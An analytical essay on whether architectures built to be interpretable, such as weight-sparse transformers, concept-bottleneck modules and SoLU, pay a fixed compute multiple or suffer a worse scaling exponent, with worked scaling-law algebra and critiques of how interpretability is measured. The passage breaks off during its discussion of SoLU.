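# Does Interpretability Cost a Fixed Multiple of Compute or a Worse Scaling Exponent?

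## Scaling laws and architectures built to be interpretable

Most interpretability research tries to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A smaller line of work builds constrained models, whose architecture or training is restricted from the start so that people can understand how they work. A constrained model usually needs more computation to reach the same performance as an unconstrained baseline, which is an ordinary network trained on the same data and tuned with equal care.

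Suppose a funder who wants interpretable models to compete with ordinary ones hears that a promising design needs ten times the compute. That figure probably comes from small models, which researchers can train repeatedly, while the models the funder cares about may use a thousand times as much compute. If the ratio is still ten at that size, the design has a fixed-multiple penalty, which is large but predictable. If the design improves more slowly than ordinary models as compute grows, the ratio was ten only at the size measured and rises without limit at larger sizes (a diverging penalty).

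### Loss, compute and the scaling law

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next in held-out text. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. At a loss of 2.3 nats, the geometric mean of those probabilities is about one in ten.

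Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about six operations per parameter per training token, two to run the model forward and four to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with 2.4 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text therefore takes roughly 7 × 10^20 operations.

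The same paper was among the first to document scaling laws for language models. Its central finding was that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, as long as one splits the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues fitted no floor to the curve, though they remarked that it must flatten out somewhere above zero. Developers now usually include the floor, as in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model of that name:

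L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

E is the irreducible loss, which the fitted curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The reducible loss is everything above E. The prefactor A sets the height of the curve. Formally, it is the reducible loss after a single operation, so its size means little on its own. The scaling exponent b sets how fast the reducible loss falls. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−b), whatever the starting point.

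In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, to test a change in how a model encodes word order. For their baseline they fitted E = 0.641, A = 26.4 and b = 0.0574. At 10^18 operations the reducible loss on that curve is 2.446, so the loss is 3.087. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 0.876 and brings the loss to 2.784. Another factor of ten brings it to 2.519. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.30 nats, the second by 0.27, and each further one by less. The fit does not determine E precisely, because Karypis and colleagues found that any value between 0.3 and 1.0 fits their five points with a typical error below 0.006 nats.

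A given compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, and most splits waste some of it. The compute-optimal frontier is the lowest loss a model family reaches at each budget with the best choice of model size and data. Estimates of the best split have changed. Kaplan and colleagues put most of any additional compute into model size, so ten times the compute meant roughly five times the parameters and twice the text. Karypis and colleagues follow a later rule of twenty tokens per parameter, under which text and model size grow in equal proportion. An architecture constrained to be interpretable may well have its own best split, and if researchers train it on the baseline's split, they can mistake the effect of a poor split for an effect of the constraint.

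### The compute multiplier

Draw both curves on one plot, with compute along the bottom and loss up the side. The constrained model's curve lies above the baseline's. One can measure the gap vertically, as a difference in loss at equal compute, or horizontally, as a ratio of compute at equal loss. The horizontal measure is the compute multiplier:

m = C_constrained / C_baseline, where both models reach the same loss.

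Its first advantage is that it converts directly into money. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, explains in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that an innovation worth a factor of two lets a company get for $5 million the coding score that used to cost $10 million. He adds that frontier companies often find factors of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. A constrained design with m = 10 loses about as much as one of the rare factor-of-10 innovations gains. A difference of 0.3 nats doesn't convert directly into money, and its size also depends on the text and the tokenizer.

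The second advantage matters more for the funder, because the trend in a loss difference can be misleading. On the fitted curve above, a constrained model that needed exactly ten times the baseline's compute at every scale would trail the baseline by 0.30 nats at 10^19 operations and by 0.20 at 10^22, which is well beyond the range of the fit. Anyone watching the loss would conclude that the design was catching up, even though it still needed ten times the compute. Conversely, a constant gap of 0.1 nats would look like a fixed penalty, but on this curve m would rise from about 2.2 to about 3.2 over the same range.

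Most researchers who use this measure are promoting an improvement, so they report its inverse. Microsoft AI's "efficiency gain" is the compute the baseline would need to match a candidate's loss, divided by the compute the candidate used, so a gain of 0.1 is an m of 10. The measure can also be calculated without a fitted scaling law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) compares training algorithms by joining the measured losses with straight lines and reading off where two methods reach equal loss.

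A compute multiplier measured at one scale may not hold at another. Microsoft AI warns that the apparent benefit of a new design often shrinks as the compute budget grows, so its developers measure the gain at several budgets before they adopt a change. In the word-order experiment, the ordinary method needed about 7 percent more compute to match the new one at the smallest size, but only 3.4 percent more at the largest. A penalty can also change with scale, so a figure like "ten times the compute" tells the funder the penalty at only one scale.

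The multiplier can also depend on how compute is measured. Counting operations is a fair way to compare ideas, because engineers have not spent years speeding up a new architecture, but it is less useful for predicting the training bill. Microsoft AI tested a layout in which every layer sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and found it slightly better than the baseline per operation (a gain of 1.03) but clearly worse per hour of training (0.82). Constrained designs tend to involve the same kind of irregular arithmetic, so their multiplier may be larger in dollars than in operations.

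### Superposition

Superposition is the leading explanation for why an interpretable network would need extra compute. A "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, such as that the text is in French or mentions a dog. Each layer holds a list of numbers, one per neuron or channel, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers span. If each feature had its own neuron, a person could read the network's state directly from the neurons' values.

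But a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, and a network can use many more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave a small network five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

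Overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step can filter out most of the noise. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) analyses the case of two features sharing a single dimension. No linear readout can recover more than half the variance of both, but a readout that also sets negative values to zero recovers nearly all of it as the features become rarer. Packing features together is therefore useful, especially in large spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

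Production language models face the same constraint, since they have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many abstract ideas, in a few thousand dimensions at most. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found strong superposition in all four families of open language models it examined.

Superposition makes a network hard to read because a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features, so its activity has no single meaning. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compressed a layer of readable neurons in a small model into an ordinary layer, and found that each ordinary neuron carried a mixture of about 150 of the original ones. Shi and colleagues caution that a neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition, because a network can also store its features at right angles to one another but not aligned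 with individual neurons. That case is easier to fix, since it only requires finding the right rotation.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, developers who prevent features from sharing neurons must build more of that larger network, which would probably take more compute.

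### Three ways to constrain a model

The most drastic approach forces most of a model's weights, the connection strengths between neurons, to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by keeping only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has so few connections that a person can trace how the model closes a quotation mark, but they estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model of similar ability.

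A second family of architectures limits how many neurons can be active at once, without constraining the weights. Korznikov and colleagues widened one part of each layer to 8,192 neurons and let only the eight most active pass on a signal for each token, which pushes each neuron towards a single meaning. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a similar design that applies the same kind of limit in selected layers.

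The third family routes predictions through named concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) insert a module between the body of the model and its output, and train it to recognise concepts from a library of more than 33,000. Each prediction is a sum of contributions from known concepts, plus a remainder for whatever the library misses. Madsen and colleagues claim that the penalty is a small offset that stays fixed as models scale.

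All three differ from tools that researchers apply to a finished model. The best known of these tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry is one feature. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to imitate the layer's computation by predicting its output from its input. These tools take compute to train, but they don't change the original model's weights, so its scaling curve, including the exponent, stays the same.

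Sparse autoencoders and transcoders can be unreliable. Korznikov and colleagues tested both on a model whose true units they knew. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the sparse autoencoder's closest entries averaged 0.47 and the transcoder's 0.71. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Doubts like these are a large part of the case for spending extra compute to build readable structure into the model itself.

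Gao and colleagues also tried a compromise. They trained a weight-sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. The ordinary model's scaling curve is unchanged, but training the sparse model takes additional compute.

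## How a fixed compute multiple differs from a worse scaling exponent

Suppose a baseline has prefactor A and exponent b, and a constrained model has prefactor A' and exponent b'. For now, we assume both have the same irreducible loss E. This is the loss that even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable, so it should depend on the text and not on the architecture. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted E separately for a modern transformer (the standard architecture of current language models), an early transformer and an LSTM (the recurrent network that transformers replaced), and found values close to 1.9 nats each time.

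To find the compute multiplier, set the two scaling laws equal, writing C for the baseline's compute and C' for the constrained model's:

E + A'·C'^(−b') = E + A·C^(−b)

E cancels, and solving for C' gives

C' = (A'/A)^(1/b') · C^(b/b')

Dividing by C then gives the multiplier:

m(C) = (A'/A)^(1/b') · C^(b/b' − 1)

Only the last factor depends on scale. If the exponents are equal, that factor is C^0, which is 1, so the penalty is a fixed multiple. If b' is smaller than b, the power on C is positive and m grows without limit as C increases.

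### When the exponents are equal

With b' = b, the formula reduces to

m = (A'/A)^(1/b)

Suppose b is 0.15 and the baseline's reducible loss at 10^20 operations is 1.0 nat, which makes A equal to 1,000. Kaplan and colleagues found a lower exponent, 0.05, but they fitted no floor. According to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, nearly every fit without a floor gives about 0.05, and in one set of results the exponent rose from 0.067 to 0.120 when a floor was added. Gundlach and colleagues quote 0.154 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, from a fit with a floor.

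Suppose the constrained model needs five times the compute at 10^20 operations. Then A'/A is 5^0.15, or about 1.27. The constrained model has 27 percent more reducible loss than the baseline at every budget. It needs five times the compute to reach any given loss, so m is still 5 at 10^26 operations.

A small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, because m is the ratio of reducible losses raised to the power 1/b, which is 6.7 here. If b were 0.05, the same 27 percent difference in reducible loss would correspond to 125 times the compute.

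A compute multiple of 5 can have several causes at once. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) uses a more detailed scaling law, in which one term of the loss falls with the number of parameters and another with the number of training tokens. The paper proves that if two architectures share the floor and both exponents, m on the compute-optimal frontier is the same at every loss. This m is the product of three ratios between the architectures: parameters needed, tokens needed, and arithmetic per parameter and token. A constrained design that needed twice the parameters, 1.25 times the tokens and twice the arithmetic per parameter and token would have m = 2 × 1.25 × 2 = 5.

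Weight sharing is a constraint that seems to multiply the compute needed by a roughly fixed factor. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained some transformers that run one block of layers twice with the same weights, and others that do the same arithmetic with separate weights for each pass. Sharing the weights multiplied the compute needed by 1.08 at 10^18 operations and by 1.06 at 10^20.

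Liu and Gore (2026) expect most architecture changes to behave this way. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, they hypothesise that generic mechanisms fix the compute exponent of current language models at one sixth, and that architectural details change only the prefactor. If they are right, m is (A'/A)^6 for any constrained design to which the same mechanisms apply.

### When the constrained model has the smaller exponent

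Keep the baseline as it is, and keep m = 5 at 10^20, but lower b' to 0.12. The power on C becomes 0.15/0.12 − 1 = 0.25, so

m(C) = 5 · (C/10^20)^0.25

Now m doubles with every sixteenfold increase in the baseline's compute and reaches about 158 at 10^26 operations. A constrained run would need 1.6 × 10^28 operations to match that baseline. The table gives m for other values of b', with m = 5 at 10^20 operations in each case.

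| Constrained model's exponent b' | m at 10^22 | m at 10^24 | m at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (same as baseline) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.14 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 13 |
| 0.13 | 10 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.12 | 16 | 50 | 158 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |

A difference of 0.01 in the exponent takes many training runs to detect, and it multiplies the penalty by 2.7 as compute grows from 10^20 to 10^26. Yet all five designs have the same multiplier at 10^20. A single test is enough only if we already know the multiplier is constant, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out for improvements.

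When the exponents differ, prefactors don't reliably show which model is more efficient. With b' = 0.12, A' is only about 305, less than a third of the baseline's 1,000, even though the constrained model is worse at every budget in the table. The prefactor is the curve's value at a single operation, and a flatter curve ends up lower when it is extended back twenty orders of magnitude to that point. In the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM also has a lower prefactor than the modern transformer (39.7 versus 86.2) but is less efficient throughout the fitted range.

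The same algebra implies that the constrained model outperforms the baseline below 1.6 × 10^17 operations. Two power laws with a common floor and different exponents cross exactly once, so a penalty that grows without bound as compute increases implies an advantage at small enough scale. I wouldn't read much into that advantage, because a scaling law may well fail at such small scales.

With a worse exponent, the multiplier also depends on which model's compute is on the axis, whereas a fixed multiple does not. If the constrained model gets the 10^26 operations instead of the baseline, it matches a baseline trained on 1.7 × 10^24, so the multiplier is 57 instead of 158, even though the two curves are the same. Chen and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues index their multipliers by the compute of the less efficient method, which here would be the constrained model, so their numbers need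 converting before they can be compared with those in the table.

### Why the loss gap shrinks in both cases

With the fixed multiple, the constrained model's loss is 0.273 nats higher than the baseline's when both train on 10^20 operations, and 0.034 nats higher at 10^26. With the worse exponent, b' = 0.12, the gap is 0.213 nats at 10^20 and 0.105 at 10^26, so it about halves even though the compute multiplier rises from 5 to 158.

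Both reducible losses approach zero as compute grows, so the gap between them does too, whatever the exponents. A narrowing loss gap is therefore no evidence that the penalty is a fixed multiple of compute.

The loss gap can also rank two designs in the wrong order. Both designs have m = 5 at 10^20 operations, but the one with the smaller exponent has the smaller gap. Its curve is flatter, so it loses less from having only a fifth of the compute it needs. A funder who compared losses at that budget would choose this design, even though its compute penalty grows without limit. It has the lower loss only until 5 × 10^20 operations.

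The ratio of the reducible losses is more informative. It stays at 1.27 under the fixed multiple but rises from 1.21 to 1.84 when b' is 0.12. On logarithmic axes, the reducible losses form two parallel lines under a fixed multiple and two lines that spread apart under a diverging penalty. However, this plot requires subtracting E, and a wrong value of E bends both lines.

### Higher floors, larger exponents and fading overheads

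A constraint could also raise the floor. A model that had to make every prediction through a fixed list of concepts might never capture some regularities in the text, however long it trained. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder that lets part of each prediction bypass their concept module, but they kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. This drop in capability at the scale they tested may or may not reflect a higher floor.

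If the constrained model has the same A and b as the baseline but a floor 0.214 nats higher, m is again 5 at 10^20, but it rises to 41 at 10^22 and about 370,000 at 10^24. Once the baseline passes 2.9 × 10^24 operations, its loss is below the constrained model's floor, and the constrained model cannot match it with any amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that the multiplier is undefined beyond such a plateau, or informally infinite. With a smaller difference in floors, this still happens, but at a higher compute.

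Fitted floors can differ without visibly affecting the measured multiplier. Chu and colleagues compared their new architecture with a standard one that also sends each token through only some of its weights. The two exponents agreed to three digits, but the new architecture had a lower fitted floor, which would make its advantage grow with scale. The standard architecture needed between 1.13 and 1.29 times the compute, with no trend across the four model sizes they trained.

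A constrained model can also have the larger exponent. With b' = 0.18, m falls from 5 at 10^20 to 2.3 at 10^22, 1.1 at 10^24 and 0.5 at 10^26. The curves cross at 1.6 × 10^24, beyond which the constrained design needs less compute. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that networks predicting the forces between atoms had better exponents when their architectures had the symmetries of the problem built in, so that rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces with it. That constraint is true of the physics, so it rules out only wrong answers, whereas requiring that people can follow the computation could also rule out correct ones.

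The compute at which two scaling curves cross depends on the assumed floor. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares image-and-text models with and without a separate vision network. It fits both kinds with a shared floor but separate exponents, calculates the compute at which their curves cross, and then repeats the calculation with higher and lower floors.

An overhead that shrinks with scale is easy to mistake for a larger exponent. The concept module of Madsen and colleagues grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows in proportion to the number of layers times the square of the width. The module accounts for about 89 percent of the parameters in their smallest models, which have a body of 10 million parameters, but only about 4 percent at 8 billion. As such an overhead shrinks, m falls towards whatever permanent multiple remains.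 Similarly, Chu and colleagues prove that a saving in the arithmetic of attention (the step in which tokens exchange information) fades as models get wider, and that the multiplier converges to a constant.

Suppose the permanent multiple is 2, and the overhead adds another 3 at 10^20 operations and shrinks tenfold for every thousandfold increase in compute. Then m is 5 at 10^20, 3.4 at 10^21, 2.3 at 10^23 and 2.03 at 10^26. The constrained design always needs more than twice the baseline's compute, but someone who fitted a power law to only the first two measurements would predict that it catches up at about 1.4 × 10^24 operations.

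Finally, m can fall and then rise when one of the two models splits its compute badly between model size and training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much more compute a model needs when it follows the split that Kaplan and colleagues recommended. They assumed that the later Chinchilla law, which favours more text, is correct. Their formula gives a multiplier of about 2.6 at 10^16 operations, almost exactly 1 at 10^19 and 3.4 at 10^22. The architecture is the same throughout, so the whole change comes from the split.

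### What is constant in a "constant offset"

Madsen and colleagues claim a "fixed scaling offset" for their concept module. Whether this is good news depends on which quantity the offset is added to.

An offset in the logarithm of compute shifts the constrained curve sideways from the baseline's, so m is constant. An offset in loss raises the curve by the same number of nats at every budget, which is the case of the higher floor, where m becomes infinite at a finite loss. An offset in the exponent tilts the curve, so a "fixed" shift from 0.15 to 0.12 produces the diverging penalty in which m grows from 5 to 158.

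Madsen and colleagues use the phrase in more than one of these senses. In one place the fixed offset is on validation loss, and elsewhere it is a shift in "the compute-optimal scaling exponents". The second description covers two exponents, one for how fast loss falls with compute and one for how fast the best model size grows with compute. For their ordinary next-token models, adding the module moved the model-size exponent from 0.528 to 0.621, but that change alone gives no information about m.

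The loss exponent rose from 0.060 to 0.070 in the same models, and from 0.053 to 0.072 in a second family that fills in masked text. Taken literally, these exponents mean that the interpretable models improve faster, and for the next-token pair m falls by about 28 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. But Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to the overhead of the concept library, which is proportionally largest in the smallest models and shrinks with scale. They expect the true long-run slope to be shallower.

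Their fitted floors support the same conclusion. For the next-token models, the floor is 1.86 nats without the module and 1.19 with it, although both predict the same text. A concept module can't make the text more predictable, so the lower floor probably comes from fitting the extra curvature that the overhead adds to the small-model results. Using those floors to extrapolate m would give the interpretable design an advantage that grows with scale, based only on the overhead in its smallest models.

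## Holding interpretability constant as models grow

The compute multiplier m means little unless the degree of interpretability is held fixed. Researchers can always lower m by constraining the model less. If they loosen the constraint gradually as they scale up, m can stay flat while the models become harder to read, so interpretability appears to require a fixed multiple of compute. If they tighten the constraint instead, m can rise even though any given degree of interpretability requires the same multiple at every scale.

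So m has to depend on two things. Let I be a measured level of interpretability, and let C_constrained(L, I) be the least training compute with which the constrained family reaches loss L at interpretability I or better. Then

m(L, I) = C_constrained(L, I) / C_baseline(L)

Whether the penalty is fixed or diverging depends on how m changes as L falls while I stays the same.

Suppose we measure interpretability by the size of a typical circuit, the part of a network that carries out one task. Call the number of connections in it s, where fewer is better, and suppose that

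m = 5 · (C/10^20)^0.25 · (100/s)

where C is the baseline's compute. With s held at 100, this is the diverging penalty of the previous section, and m reaches 50 at 10^24 operations. But if the circuits grow from 100 connections to 1,000 over that range, m is 5 at both ends, and anyone who recorded only loss and compute would report a fixed multiple. The opposite mistake is just as easy. Drop the middle factor, so that the penalty really is fixed, and let the circuits shrink from 100 connections to 10. Now m rises from 5 to 50 and appears to diverge.

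### Why a fixed setting is not enough

The easiest thing to hold constant is a setting in the training code, such as the fraction of weights allowed to be nonzero. Researchers have done this to make models more efficient, and the penalty has looked like a fixed multiple. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) found that sparsity acts as a similar constant factor at every model size. In *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025), a model with half its weights at zero performed like an ordinary model with 87 percent as many parameters, and a model with three quarters at zero performed like one with 62 percent. In the law fitted in *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), sparsity also changes the coefficient of the parameter term but not the exponent, though the paper found that excessive sparsity limits how well models scale.

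This is encouraging, but keeping a fixed fraction of weights at zero doesn't keep a neuron equally readable as the model widens. With three quarters of the weights at zero, a neuron that can read from 2,000 channels has 500 connections, and one in a model ten times as wide has 5,000.

The choice of what to hold constant can even change the exponent. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the width of one part of each layer and the number of neurons active at once, K. Their fit is

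loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the width as a multiple of the model's basic dimension. Cutting K from 64 to 8 takes about 2.3 times the width to offset. Now scale up from M = 32 and K = 8, where one neuron in 1,024 is active. If that fraction stays constant, K grows with M and loss falls as M^(−0.053). If K stays at 8, loss falls only as M^(−0.038). To match a tenfold widening of the first family, the second would have to become about 25 times as wide. That calculation goes beyond the widths Korznikov and colleagues trained, but it shows that one formula can yield two different exponents.

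The formula doesn't determine which family keeps interpretability constant. Finding out would require scoring the neurons at several widths, and Korznikov and colleagues scored only one sparse model. They had a language model describe each neuron from the text that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new examples. The predictions were right 87 percent of the time for the sparse model and 61 percent for an unconstrained model with the same loss and one eighth the width. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

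### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure capability and interpretability together, using weight-sparse transformers. They trained the models on Python code and measured capability by the loss on that code. For interpretability, they wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. In one, the model has to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a string that opened with a single one. In another, it has to determine whether a variable is a set or a string.

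For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest circuit in the model that reaches a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent on the right answer. It prunes neurons and channels by freezing them at their average value. The interpretability score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of connections left. At equal loss on ordinary code, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model, which has no sparsity constraint. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and Gao and colleagues could explain every step of it. Understanding a circuit by hand still took them about a day.

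Four settings change the trade-off in different ways:

- Fewer nonzero weights in a model of the same total size give smaller circuits but a higher loss.
- A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights improves on both counts. It has more possible places to put each connection, and fewer connections per neuron.
- Limiting how many neurons are active at once helps up to a point, after which it makes the trade-off worse.
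- More training text lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

The effect of training text matters most for a scaling study because larger models on the compute-optimal frontier also train on more text. A researcher who follows that frontier at a fixed sparsity could therefore get steadily larger circuits, which would make m too low for the larger models. Extra width could compensate, but the researcher would have to measure how much each model size needs.

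The results at larger sizes are less encouraging. Gao and colleagues report that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while preserving interpretability "remains a challenge", and they kept that sentence in the version they presented at ICML in 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes the same obstacle. The compute penalty of 100 to 1,000 times applies to running the models as well as training them.

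### How much of the cost is hardware

Some of this extra compute is due to the design of the chips. Modern graphics processors contain tensor cores, circuits that quickly multiply large solid blocks of numbers. Scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues cite figures for Nvidia's H100 of about 989 trillion operations per second for the tensor cores and about 60 trillion for everything else, a ratio of roughly 16. In their tests, the slower general-purpose cores worked better once fewer than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero, because they can skip the zeros.

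Better chips would narrow this gap but probably not close it. Gao and colleagues argue that a chip for sparse models needs extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, so it can never be as dense as a chip built for solid blocks. They conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. Even if they are right, a factor of 16 at every size is a fixed-multiple penalty. Software can also recover some of it. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) presents GPU code for irregular sparsity in the feedforward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. The savings in time, energy and memory grew with model size.

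Another part of the extra compute could grow with scale. Ordinary training performs six operations on each weight for each token. Two run the model forward, two pass the error signal back to earlier layers, and two compute how the weight should change. A sparse model can skip its zero weights in the first four operations but not easily in the last two, because the training method has to check whether any weight now at zero should replace one in use. Gao and colleagues expect this step to become the bottleneck as models grow.

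If a fraction f of the weights is nonzero, training takes 4 + 2/f operations per nonzero weight instead of 6. At one weight in a thousand that is 2,004 operations, or 334 times the ordinary figure. What happens at larger sizes depends on what stays fixed:

| Channels a neuron can read from | Overhead with 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero | Overhead with 20 connections per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 334 | 34 |
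| 20,000 | 334 | 334 |
| 200,000 | 334 | 3,334 |

If the fraction of nonzero weights stays fixed as the network widens, the overhead is constant, but each neuron goes from 2 connections to 200. Fixing the number of connections per neuron is probably closer to holding readability constant, but the overhead then grows in proportion to the width. This overhead is not the same as m, because a well-placed nonzero weight may lower the loss more than an ordinary weight does. Still, it could make m grow without limit even if sparse networks represent language just as well.

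That growth may be avoidable. Gao and colleagues think one could approximate the check on the zero weights or spread it over many training steps. The optimiser's running averages also cover every weight, but training got noticeably worse when Gao and colleagues kept only the important entries.

Their models also begin dense and become sparse over the first half of training. About a quarter of the weights are nonzero on average over the whole run, so even arithmetic that skipped every zero weight would cut forward-pass compute only fourfold. This may be easy to fix, since they also tried schedules that reach the target sparsity within a few steps and got a similar final loss.

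### What the results leave open

Gao and colleagues don't say whether the penalty they found is a fixed multiple of compute or a worse scaling exponent. They give no scaling law for sparse models at a fixed circuit size to compare with one for dense models. They also warn that their settings changed over time, which makes numbers from different plots hard to compare.

The range of 100 to 1,000 is too wide to distinguish a fixed multiple from a worse exponent. It would fit a constant multiple of 300, but also a penalty that rises from 100 to 1,000 as the dense model's compute grows a hundredfold, which would mean that the sparse model's exponent is only two thirds of the dense model's. The finding that wider models have a better trade-off also fits both cases, because more compute gives lower loss and smaller circuits under either kind of penalty. The question is how that improvement compares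 with the improvement from using the same compute on a dense model.

The trouble beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters could be an early sign of divergence or a problem of technique. Gao and colleagues list several inefficiencies that they expect to reduce, including many neurons that stop responding to anything during training. They also suggest, more pessimistically, that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case no amount of compute would reach the target level of I, and m would be infinite there. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the company's summary of the work, says the findings do not guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

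### Whether the circuits are real

All of this assumes that circuit size measures interpretability. A circuit found by pruning is sufficient for its task, but the full model may do the task in another way. Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuit is also necessary by deleting it and leaving the rest of the model, which badly damaged performance. They accept that a stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant neuron's value with values it takes on other inputs, instead of with its average. That test was much harder to pass in early experiments.

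A researcher who replicated the method on simple stories found clear failures. In one test, the researcher pruned the model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The resulting circuit had more than 95 percent accuracy and about 30 nodes, compared with around 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". In another test, the researcher pruned on sentences about two people of opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits chose the wrong pronoun almost every time when the genders matched, although the full model was right in 81 percent of such cases. These circuits were small and readable but left out the computation the model relied on.

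The replication confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, and its criticism applies to the pruning, not to sparse training. But the pruning flaw is a serious problem for measuring m, because the algorithm has more neurons to choose from in a larger model, so spurious circuits could become easier to find as models grow. Interpretability would then appear to hold steady or improve when it had not.

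Better evidence for weight sparsity comes from a test that doesn't involve circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule could predict when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write rules to describe those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least three quarters of the lost performance, while restoring the weight only where the rule didn't apply could recover at most one quarter. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

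Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as readable only if its rule held reliably across ten fresh samples of text. About 15 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's model passed, as did 9.6 percent in a sparse model from the replication. The rates were 1.5 percent in that sparse model's dense counterpart and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. These results make it hard to argue that sparse models are readable just because of pruning.

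This result is still limited. Most nonzero weights failed, the rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and the dense counterpart had the same architecture but was not matched on loss. The absolute rates also moved by up to 30 percentage points when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the language model that wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. A scaling study that switched to a newer language model halfway through could therefore record a large change in I that had nothing to do with size. They leave testing whether the rates hold up in larger sparse models to future work.

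A count of weights or connections is comparable across models only if the units are the same. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, rewrote a one-layer model of 2.9 million parameters as 331 million direct connections between more readable units. Many of the large connections were useless or harmful. For example, the strongest one from the token "IN" to the output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing the least effective 70 percent of the connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but the helpful ones still outnumbered the model's original parameters.

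### Computation that escapes the constraint

Even an accurate measure of the constrained part of a model can miss computation that has moved elsewhere. The clearest example is SoLU, an activation function that Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret (*Softmax Linear Units*, 2022). SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax, which gives most of the weight to the largest values in the layer. A signal of 4 on one neuron and 0 on three others passes through almost unchanged, while a signal of 1 on each of four neurons shrinks to a quarter on each. This pushes the network to give each feature its own neuron.

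In preliminary experiments, models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, so they needed roughly 1.4 to 2 times the parameters for the same performance. The penalty was greater for larger models, as it would be if interpretability worsened the scaling exponent.

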